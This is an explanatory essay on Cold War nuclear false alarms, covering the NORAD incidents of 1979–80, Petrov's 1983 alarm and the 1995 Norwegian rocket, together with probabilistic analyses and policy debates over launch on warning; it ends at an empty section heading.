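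Brown explained the incident to Carter in a top-secret memorandum, part of Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, so they began alerting other commands, and the duty director at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, however, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed that the sensor data did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites, which were working normally, had detected none. The conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alert.

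By then, ten fighters and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post had taken off. The command post was the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, but neither the president nor the defense secretary was aboard.

Popular accounts go further: Kimball (2019) in *Arms Control Today* and Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) state that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered any American nuclear force to a higher state of alert. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but his claim was specific, the White House could check it, and he admitted other mistakes in the same memorandum.

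The usual explanation of the cause is also doubtful. UPI (2019) reports that a lieutenant colonel accidentally loaded a war-games tape into the warning computer. According to the National Security Archive, nobody loaded a wrong tape. NORAD was running the attack software to test its new computers, and the software "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The staff could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 NORAD's commander still did not know whether to blame a person, the computer or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but was refused the money.

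The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter on 14 November that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not heard about the warning at the time. Washington's reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Americans could hardly blame Moscow for worrying. He wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

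### Real missiles from the Kuriles

On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, for troop training. Launches from this area were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile, the area in which it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., two minutes before the conference began. The president's command aircraft started to roll as the conference opened. Five minutes later, the officers established that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, which ended the doubt. Odom thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference, but that calling it was prudent.

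Odom mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater say there were four and date the launches to 15 March. The missiles were real, so a second kind of sensor would only have confirmed the launch. The mistake was about where one of them was going, and the officers needed to track it for a few more minutes to correct it.

### The chip that wrote twos

To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack report. The spaces for the number of missiles normally contained zeros. In the spring of 1980, a fault in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

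Brown reported the false warning to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the display at the alternate center in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody alerted any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

The fault returned at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes of the first display they had still ordered the alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in the aircraft. Six minutes after the first false report, the display showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen began to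 show 200 missiles.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference. His screen then showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly landed. By this time the command posts were convinced the data were false, because their sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and their displays showed different attacks.

The duty officer then escalated to a threat assessment conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The president's command aircraft taxied into position but did not take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than a Soviet ICBM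 would have taken to arrive.

NORAD had installed software to catch the error if it happened again, and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. On the afternoon of 6 June, the error recurred and the software missed it. Displays showed 2,000 ICBMs at Strategic Air Command, 2,020 at the alternate center and six at the Pentagon. The bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, notes that the president's command aircraft did not move. A NORAD chronology published by the National Security Archive shows that the missile display conference ended four minutes after the first false display. Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

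Investigators blamed a 46-cent integrated circuit. They probably found the right part, but a fault that turned zeros into twos does not obviously explain why displays showed 9,000 missiles or six. In July, Defense Secretary Brown wrote to President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### Who woke Brzezinski?

The most famous story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official who later ran the CIA. Brzezinski told him that Odom telephoned at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked Odom to check that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back and reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to call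 the president, Odom rang a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the call to 9 November 1979, and Inter Press Service later did the same. Kimball, in an otherwise almost identical passage, dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because that alarm began shortly before three in the morning, lasted long enough for three telephone calls and involved bomber crews. The November alarm was over in under six minutes, and Brown denied that any bombers took part. The figure of 2,200 also points to June, since it looks like the output of a machine that was writing twos. Odom was certainly listening on 3 June, since he described that night's conference call as "eerie".

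The story still has problems. A fault that wrote twos should not have produced a count of 250 missiles, and the command posts recognized within minutes that the data were false. Gates was repeating someone else's recollection, and Brzezinski may have confused the alarm with Odom's documented four o'clock call in October 1979. If the conference records are right, the alarm did not reach Carter that night. He saw a fact sheet about it on the morning of 5 June, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive.

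### Repairs

After the November alarm, Brown had told Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". By 7 June he considered the situation "very serious". He still did not expect a false warning to cause a launch, but he feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom wanted an outside commission and argued that the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Air Command should not investigate the problem alone.

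NORAD removed the missile numbers from its line-check message. It added error checks, a screen showing what it was sending to other command posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever it transmitted a real warning. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, he now first had to compare NORAD's report with data coming directly from the sensors. In September 1980 NORAD opened a separate test facility, after its computers had drawn the attention of two senators and the world's press.

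*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, concluded that these changes should prevent the same errors. However, it found the underlying computers inadequate and said NORAD should not have to use the Pentagon's standard equipment. NORAD had conceived its system in 1968 but did not bring it into service until 1979. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that the system still used incompatible computers and that the central command post still lacked an uninterruptible power supply.

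The Press (1980), a New Zealand newspaper, reported a claim by the Soviet news agency TASS that the June malfunction had put the world "on the brink of a nuclear war" for several minutes. Hart and Goldwater replied, in effect, that the United States had come nowhere near one. They had the better argument, because bomber crews who have started their engines still need several more orders before they can attack. But the senators noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have coped if a real attack had followed.

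### Petrov's alarm

Soviet warning systems also mistook test data for an attack. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East was showing his equipment to a senior party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China. According to Podvig, the alarm went to every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, a computer treated the track of an American missile used for calibration as real. The General Staff did not begin the launch procedure on either occasion.

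The best-known Soviet false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Serpukhov-15, the command center for the warning satellites, when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported more launches, five in all by most accounts, and raised the alarm to "missile attack". In the popular account, Petrov had to decide whether to tell his superiors that a war had begun, and he saved the world by distrusting the computer and reporting a false alarm.

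Petrov correctly judged from mixed evidence that the warning was false. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but could not see the missiles in the satellite's pictures. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, the Americans would not begin one with so few missiles, and the satellites, in regular service for less than a year, might be unreliable. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

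Podvig disputes the rest of the story. The computer's alarm seems to have gone automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff, so Petrov was not holding it back. He added an assessment for officers who received such alarms fairly regularly. Podvig found no evidence that these officers were preparing to treat this alarm as genuine or considering a response, and he describes no movement of Soviet forces. Even if they had believed the alarm, the next step would have been the preliminary command, not a launch order.

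Podvig infers from incomplete evidence that the General Staff would probably have rejected the alarm even without Petrov. The inference is reasonable because Soviet radars would have found no missiles by the time real ones should have come into view. Petrov's report probably ended the doubt sooner, at a time when relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad. That was a considerable achievement, though a smaller one than preventing a nuclear war on his own.

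### Yeltsin's briefcase

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew toward the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 kilometers. The Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, detected it, and the warning system apparently generated an alarm.

Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site. Norway later changed how it gave notice.

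The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with military leaders during the incident. His statement became the basis for claims that Russia had been minutes from launching its missiles. Podvig doubts that the briefcase was activated that day, because no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed it. He cites a message from Bruce Blair, who had every reason to prefer the more alarming version, as some evidence that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

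Information about the rocket reached a command center in Moscow, but it is unclear how long anyone there took it for a threat. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defenses had shot the rocket down, then withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no missile defenses in the area. No account of the incident describes the leadership sending even the preliminary command.

### Did the safeguards work, or were people lucky?

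Brown and the two senators thought the record showed that the safeguards worked. Scholars of organizations call this the high-reliability view, which holds that an organization can run dangerous technology safely if it has independent checks and well-trained people who are free to question the machines. In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors revealed the computer's mistake, and officers trusted the sensors. NORAD also seems to have learned something between the two alarms, since it launched ten fighters in November and none in June.

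In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan treated the alarms as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan argued that the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the command system's design. Officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual, and so convinced themselves that the system was "foolproof". Sagan thought the outcome might have been worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm, or if a serious political crisis had made officers more nervous.

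The causes of the American alarms support Sagan. Between October 1979 and June 1980, a piece of space debris, a test program, a Soviet exercise and a faulty circuit each led to a threat assessment conference. Before the November alarm, NORAD had seen the danger of testing on its live computers but could not get the money to avoid it. In June, the faulty circuit raised the alarm through a message meant to make communications more reliable. The coincidence Sagan describes is also easy to imagine, because the November test program and the Soviet missile launches in March were only four months apart. If they had happened together, the satellites would have confirmed that some missiles were in the air.

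It is harder to show that people would have failed to cope. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning systems kept failing after 1980 without triggering alert measures. If so, the faults continued, as Sagan would expect, but officers were containing them earlier.

A complete log of faults, including those that operators caught at once, would help to decide between the two views. If the high-reliability view is right, the same kinds of fault should become rarer and officers should need less time to recognize new ones. If Sagan is right, new combinations of faults should keep appearing, some created by earlier repairs. NORAD did not record equipment errors before June 1980, so that comparison is impossible for the first twenty years, and the Soviet record is even less complete.

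False alarms during a confrontation would be even more revealing. Sagan found several from the Cuban missile crisis, some involving NORAD, that had been almost unknown for years. They show that a false warning can occur in a crisis without starting a war, but they came before launch on warning was a practical option. Petrov's case is the closest later test. He doubted the warning partly because an attack out of the blue made no sense and because the reported attack was so small. Neither reason would have applied to a false report of a thousand missiles during a war in Europe.

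Unannounced exercises could test that case if the organizers mixed false data with a simulated real attack and counted both how often crews dismissed the real attack and how often they believed the false data. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that only one obeyed. The others were right to ignore the order, but their commanders may have wondered whether those centers would obey a genuine one.

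## How does a shorter deadline raise the risk from a false warning?

A shorter deadline gives officers less time to discover that a warning is false, so more false warnings remain unexplained when a leader has to choose. The increase can be far out of proportion to the minutes lost. A short deadline may also leave no time to check the warning against a second kind of sensor. It is much harder to say how often a false warning would end in a launch, because nobody knows how a leader would respond to an unexplained alarm.

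### Alarms that outlast the deadline

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning system produces two serious false alarms a year and that officers need 1.5 minutes on average to recognize one as false. Suppose also that these times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and a few drag on. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *T* minutes is then

e^(−*T*/1.5).

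Halving the deadline from 8 minutes to 4 raises the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline from about 0.005 to about 0.07. With two alarms a year, unresolved alarms become about fourteen times as common, rising from about one a century to about one every seven years.

The result depends heavily on the average time. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses the same formula for minor alarms, but gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely average, with a possible range of 1 to 6 minutes.

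| Deadline | Unresolved alarms a year, average 1.5 minutes | Unresolved alarms a year, average 3.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| 4 minutes | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 8 minutes | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 12 minutes | 0.0007 | 0.06 |

With the slower average, more alarms outlast every deadline, but halving the deadline from 8 minutes to 4 only triples their number.

An average of 1.5 minutes to resolve an alarm looks too short for serious alarms. In March 1980, at least seven minutes passed before officers established that Soviet missiles were falling on Kamchatka. If the average were 1.5 minutes, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would last that long, so such a long one would be unlikely among the just six threat assessment conferences that NORAD held between 1977 and 1983. The exponential distribution is also an assumption, which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge they chose for mathematical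 reasons, not from data. It implies that an alarm still unexplained after five minutes is as likely to be explained in the next minute as a new one, which seems wrong for a fault that is hard to diagnose.

An unresolved alarm leads to a mistaken launch only if NORAD calls a missile attack conference and the president decides to fire. If the deadline passes without an order from the president, the missiles stay in their silos. If one unresolved alarm in a hundred led to a launch, a mistaken launch would happen about once in 700 years with a 4-minute deadline and about once in 10,000 years with an 8-minute deadline. This comparison assumes that the deadline doesn't affect the president's choice. A hurried president might be more inclined to fire, or might distrust a warning that nobody had time to examine.

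Some early models left these steps out. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Navy lieutenant's thesis, criticized two of them. Bernard Bereanu had treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as linked machines, each automatically setting off the next. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey had assumed that retaliation became automatic if an alarm was still unresolved when time ran out to launch the missiles before they were destroyed. Marsh objected that people checked the data at every stage and that separate computers handled warning and launch.

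She also pointed out that waiting can expose a false warning. If the screens predict impact in 10 minutes and the officers are still conferring after 15, there was probably no attack. But this only helps a leader willing to let the deadline pass.

### Why a warning is most convincing in a crisis

A leader's confidence in an alarm should depend partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of this effect.

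In a hypothetical case, sensors give one convincing false alarm a year and are certain to detect a real attack, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Over a thousand years, there would be about a thousand false alarms and one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 0.1 percent.

In a two-week crisis, the chance of an attack might be 5 percent. The sensors are as reliable as before, so the chance of a false alarm during the two weeks is about 1 in 26. Out of 10,000 such crises, 500 would include an attack, and the other 9,500 would produce about 365 false alarms. Of those 865 alarms, about 58 percent would be real.

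In a crisis, an alarm that a leader could safely dismiss in a quiet year is more likely true than false. Leaders therefore have the most reason to trust a warning when a mistaken launch would do the most damage, because the other side's forces would probably also be on alert and ready to retaliate. A president who fired on every such alarm would still start the war himself in about 42 of 100 cases.

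No leader would know the chance of an attack precisely. If that chance were 1 percent, the alarm would be real 21 percent of the time, and if it were 20 percent, 87 percent of the time. False alarms might also become more common in a crisis, as both sides moved forces and held exercises. If they became three times as common, the 58 percent would fall to about 31 percent. A well-informed leader would allow for the higher rate, but only if someone had noticed it.

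Wright notes that relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time of the November 1979 alarm, so the warning met some skepticism from the start. The same display might have looked more plausible a few months later, after the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan.

Even a 58 percent chance that the attack is real may not justify a launch. Launching would be the better choice only if the extra harm from waiting through a real attack were at least 73 percent as great as the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. A president with submarines safely at sea would find that hard to believe.

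More time would also improve the evidence. If officers cleared up false alarms in 1.5 minutes on average, an alarm would be more likely to be real the longer it lasted, because checking would not clear a real attack. In the quiet year, an alarm would have a 0.1 percent chance of being real when it began, 1.4 percent if it was still unresolved after 4 minutes, and 17 percent after 8. A leader with the shorter deadline would face more unresolved alarms and have weaker evidence about each.

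### What a second sensor adds

Supporters of a launch-on-warning option accept that sensors can give false warnings. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, lists redundant sensors among their usual answers. Dual phenomenology goes further than simple redundancy by using sensors that detect different physical effects. For example, sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket engine to an infrared satellite, but a radar will detect nothing there.

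McDonnell Douglas's analysts had great faith in this rule. In their 1971 study, published by the National Security Archive, they called the chance of a false alarm from any single warning system "negligible" and the chance of correlated false alarms from two systems measuring different things "infinitesimal".

The White House had used much worse figures two years earlier. In his 1969 *Talking Paper on Firing on Warning*, Lawrence Lynn wrote that half of the initial reports from the over-the-horizon radars were false, and that another 10 minutes of processing cut the share to 10 percent. He also wrote that the northern early-warning radars produced 40 to 50 false reports a year.

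Lynn was supplying arguments against launch on warning, so he had reason to stress the errors. His count of false reports also included many that officers quickly dismissed. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with "negligible". They also show how much time accuracy required, since a submarine-launched missile could reach Washington during those 10 minutes of processing.

McDonnell Douglas was closer to the truth about two sensors raising false alarms together by chance. Suppose, using Lynn's figures, that the satellite raises one false alarm a year and the northern radars raise 45. If a radar report counts as confirmation when it comes within 10 minutes before or after the satellite's, a chance match would occur about once in 600 years. A convincing match would be much rarer, because the two reports would also have to agree roughly on where the missiles came from and where they were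 going.

Marsh made a similar calculation for the system of the 1980s. She took a rate of one serious false alarm a year from NORAD's records. If the president were willing to act on one sensor, he might face a false alarm that could lead to a launch about once a year. If two kinds of sensor had to be wrong together, a second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. That limit left 3 minutes of an ICBM's flight for launching the American missiles. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of such an overlap is 27 in 525,600, and the average wait would be about 19,467 years. A submarine attack would allow only 9 minutes for the overlap, so the average wait would be 58,400 years. She concluded that under the two-sensor rule the United States "will probably never accidentally launch a retaliatory strike".

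Her calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely. If even one false alarm in a hundred had a cause that affected both kinds of sensor report, a double false alarm would occur about once a century instead of once in 19,467 years.

A single error or event can mislead several warning checks at once. Barrett points out in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later RAND paper, that dual phenomenology, which requires both satellites and radars to detect an attack, cannot prevent a false alarm that begins outside the sensors, as with the faulty chip of 1980. Nor can it screen out an event that looks like an attack to both, such as the launch of a real missile for some other purpose. According to the National Security Archive, the test data of November 1979 appeared simultaneously at several command posts. Officers who had only compared their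 screens might have mistaken one error for independent confirmation.

In both years the officers caught the mistake by checking the sensors, which partly supports the rule. The rule would have been less useful if they had had time only to look at their displays.

In a crisis, NORAD's standard for confirming an attack became easier to meet. Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a "high-confidence" assessment. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, one faulty sensor could produce that assessment. NORAD also worried about sabotage, so in a crisis it could treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

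A president might then count the same intelligence twice. It would already have led him to think an attack more likely, and he would hear that NORAD had high confidence without realizing that the intelligence had contributed to that confidence too.

A short deadline could leave no time to confirm a warning with a second sensor. Marsh estimated that a president who insisted on radar confirmation of a submarine attack would have at most 2.5 minutes to decide, and perhaps none. By her figures, acting on one sensor would cut the average wait for a false alarm that could lead to a launch from thousands of years to one year. The real difference is smaller because a single cause can produce false alarms in both sensors, but losing the second sensor could still matter more than losing a few minutes of checking.

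### Published estimates

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modeled the steps from warning to launch and compared the time available with NORAD's false-alarm data. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and that both superpowers apparently expected to be forced into it in a serious crisis. Under that policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

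The 50 percent figure is the chance, during a crisis, of an alarm that could trigger an attack. It is not the chance of war, because such an alarm might not lead to a decision to attack. Wallace and colleagues also did not estimate how often crises would occur.

The appendix by Barrett and colleagues takes its estimates of the time available from the 1986 article, and they are partly guesses. For an American president acting on one sensor, the best guess was about 20 minutes in an ICBM attack and just over 3 minutes in a submarine attack. For a Soviet leader facing submarine missiles, it was zero. If a minor alarm takes 3.5 minutes on average to resolve, about 3 in 1,000 would last past the American deadline for ICBMs, and about 2 in 5 would last past the one for submarine missiles.

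The number of alarms is also disputable. Missile display conferences about a possible threat rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. In a response to an earlier paper by Sennott and Crissey, Marsh refused to call these conferences false alarms and attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that either the United States or Russia would launch because of a false warning. They built a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. In their model, a mistaken launch in a calm period happens only if a serious alarm reaches the leader and the leader decides to launch. In a crisis, a minor alarm can start the same sequence if it is still unresolved at the deadline. They ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs from ranges they considered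 credible.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minor alarms | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD records, 1977–1983 |
| Serious alarms | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD records, 1977–1983 |
| Average time to resolve a minor alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier models |
| Chance of a crisis | 0 to 6 percent a year, most likely 2 | Mainly the Cuban missile crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
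| Share of alarms that suggest ICBMs, not submarine missiles | 0 to 100 percent | Guess |
| Chance that a leader launches, calm period | 0 to 100 percent, average 33 | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Chance that a leader launches, crisis | 0 to 100 percent, average 50 | No cases |

The average yearly chance of a mistaken launch was 2 percent. The median was 0.9 percent, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. Assuming that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times lowered the average to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

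The last two inputs are the weakest. The researchers began by treating every probability of launch as equally likely, then adjusted for the times a leader had faced such an alarm and not fired. After *n* such cases, this method gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2). With Yeltsin in 1995 as the only case, the result is one in three, which reflects how little evidence there is and provides almost no information about leaders.

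Perversely, removing a supposed near miss from the record also raises the method's estimate. If Yeltsin never faced a decision about launching, as Podvig's account suggests, there are no cases and the average rises to one in two. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues found that fewer false alarms did not reduce the estimated risk proportionally, because the estimate was then based on fewer harmless alarms.

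The absence of a nuclear war does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without a mistaken launch would be strong evidence only against a yearly risk above about 8 percent. If the risk were 2 percent every year, the chance of going 37 years without a mistaken launch would still be about 47 percent.

If both countries kept their missile submarines so far from each other's coasts that the missiles took as long to arrive as ICBMs, the estimated median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If leaders would believe a warning only in a crisis, it would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 percent. This comparison is more useful than the totals because the guesses about leaders affect the risk both before and after the move, so they distort the comparison less. But the size of the benefit still depends on how quickly officers resolve alarms and how many alarms seem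 to come from submarines.

Other estimates of nuclear risk cover more than false warnings. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2018) used Bayes' rule to estimate a more than 50 percent chance of nuclear war over 66 years, or about 1 percent a year, through a crisis, an accident or misperception, or a conventional war. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear risk, reached a similar figure for all causes. The agreement with Barrett and colleagues is weaker support than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman and estimated the risk from only one route to war.

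Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that such methods can reveal overlooked paths to nuclear war, but that a thorough assessment needs much more research. Barrett's later RAND paper kept the fault tree but left out the probabilities.

Better data might improve estimates of how often alarms occur and how long they last, but Barrett and colleagues say that NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. They also had to assume that Soviet procedures were roughly equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch, the model probably overstates the Soviet share of the risk.

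## What did officials and analysts argue during the Cold War for and against a rapid-launch option?

Supporters of a launch-on-warning option in the United States argued that it would discourage a Soviet attack on American missile silos, while opponents argued that it would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Hardly anyone in either camp wanted a president to use it. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst who made the case for the option in January 1971, added that he was "not advocating" its adoption. The two camps mostly argued about whether the United States should have the option and how much Soviet leaders should know about it.

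### An attack on empty silos

In a paper that the National Security Archive has published, Perez argued that new satellites and radars would give the United States enough warning to get its Minuteman missiles "off the ground in time". A Soviet attack would then hit empty silos and still bring "intolerable damage" on the Soviet Union. If Soviet leaders learned this, they would not attack, and the United States would never need to launch.

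Harold Brown made a similar case to Kissinger that May. He thought the ability to launch on unambiguous warning would make an attack on Minuteman "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. He conceded that launching on warning was not a "sure tactic" and did not necessarily want to make it a doctrine.

An attacker also faced a timing problem, as Burr explains in his account of a January 1971 meeting that Brown attended. If the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles at the bomber bases and ICBMs at the silos at the same moment, the bases would be hit first, and the president would know the attack was real while the Minuteman missiles were still intact. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, its ICBMs would be in flight for many minutes before any explosion. Brown pointed out that this risked an American launch on warning.

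Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government on weapons, argued in the journal *International Security* in 1979–80 that launch under attack could strengthen deterrence. But he did not think that American missiles could destroy the Soviet reserve in its silos. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he said that after a first strike the Soviet Union would certainly be ready to launch its remaining missiles under attack. American ICBMs would take 30 minutes to arrive, and submarine missiles 10 or 15, so the Soviet silos would be empty by then. This weakens one offensive reason for launching quickly, but not Perez's argument, which only requires the American missiles to survive and threaten something Soviet leaders value.

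K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on Kissinger's staff, disagreed with Brown and worried that the capability would encourage one side or the other to act rashly in a crisis. In a crisis, a Soviet leader might already fear an American attack, whereas Perez and Brown had imagined one calmly deciding whether to attack. Burr suggests that Washington might then raise its alert level so that it could launch on warning if necessary, making the Kremlin even more anxious.

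### A cheap way to save the missiles

Launch on warning was also inexpensive, which the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* identifies as its main advantage. Alternatives included Carter's plan to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. In 1981 Congress was also considering basing missiles on aircraft and small submarines. Medalia judged that only launch on warning and "dust defense" could technically protect the ICBMs in the near term. Dust defense meant setting off nuclear charges near the silos to throw debris into the path of incoming warheads.

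Some senators wanted the government to reconsider launch on warning. In May 1981 the Senate voted to add $31.2 million for a sensor system that its advocates said would make such a launch easier. But the option was cheap only if the existing warning and command systems were good enough. The Joint Chiefs concluded that year that they were not, which was one reason the Reagan administration pushed to improve them.

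Other critics denied that the silos needed protection. According to Medalia, they pointed out that neither country had ever flown an ICBM over the North Pole, where unknown variations in gravity and magnetism might throw it off course. They added that a Soviet attack would have to coordinate thousands of warheads and work almost perfectly the first time. American intelligence officials replied that twenty years of measurements had made the errors small. Other defenders of the missile program argued that what mattered was whether Soviet leaders believed they could destroy the silos.

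Yet even the people who thought the silos were safe listed an American launch on warning among the things an attacker would fear.

### Keeping Moscow guessing

At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, said that Minuteman missiles launched on warning could cause 80 million Soviet casualties by themselves. He and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Soviet planners unsure whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy, and did not want to announce one. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational".

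Ambiguity about whether the United States would launch on warning seemed useful because Soviet planners would have to plan for the chance that their warheads would hit empty silos, while the president remained free to wait. The National Security Archive suggests that officials also hoped to make Soviet diplomacy more cautious. That would explain why Kissinger valued the uncertainty even though he thought a Soviet attack on the silos would be extremely difficult.

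But Soviet leaders who suspected that the United States would launch on warning also had to fear American false alarms. By Schelling's reasoning, they might respond by requiring less evidence before launching their own missiles. Gerard Smith had weighed this danger against the deterrent value during the 1970 arms talks and decided that the danger was greater. Soviet leaders may not have been very uncertain about American plans anyway, since General Ogarkov apparently already believed that American military manuals assumed launch on warning.

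### War by accident

The 1969 White House paper that called firing on warning "dangerous and irresponsible" was a briefing for Kissinger to use with newspaper columnists. The White House had a political reason to attack the idea, because some opponents of its missile-defense plans had proposed it. Six years later, Kissinger wanted the Soviet Union to think that the United States might fire on warning.

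Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, was on the other side of the missile-defense debate but also opposed launch on warning in 1969. According to the magazine *Science for the People*, he considered it "technically viable" but feared what would happen after a false alarm, or after a small or accidental Soviet attack. Better sensors would not remove the second danger, because the warning of such an attack would be accurate.

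Gerard Smith objected to rapid launch as early as 1960, when he headed the State Department's policy planning staff. NATO's commander wanted a missile force that could react two to five minutes after warning and could also survive an attack. Smith asked why a force that could survive an attack would need to react instantly. In 1970 he told the Soviet delegation that planning to fire on warning signals alone would "increase the risks of unwanted war".

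Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" and "dangerous" at the 1975 meeting. Kissinger answered that the government could arrange its command system so that no missile was launched without presidential authority. Such a system would prevent an unauthorized launch but would not stop a president from ordering one because of a false warning. In June 1980, less than three weeks after a faulty chip had twice sent bomber crews to their aircraft, Iklé criticized the idea again in a Washington Post article titled "The Growing Risk of War by Accident". He later served in the Reagan administration, which kept the option.

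The political scientist John Steinbruner (1984), in his *Scientific American* article *Launch under Attack*, treated the pressure to adopt a rapid-launch option as a symptom of a nuclear balance that was growing less stable. If he was right, removing the option from the war plan would have left the vulnerable silos and the fear of a first strike in place, and a frightened government might have improvised a launch anyway.

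### Should a president have to decide in minutes?

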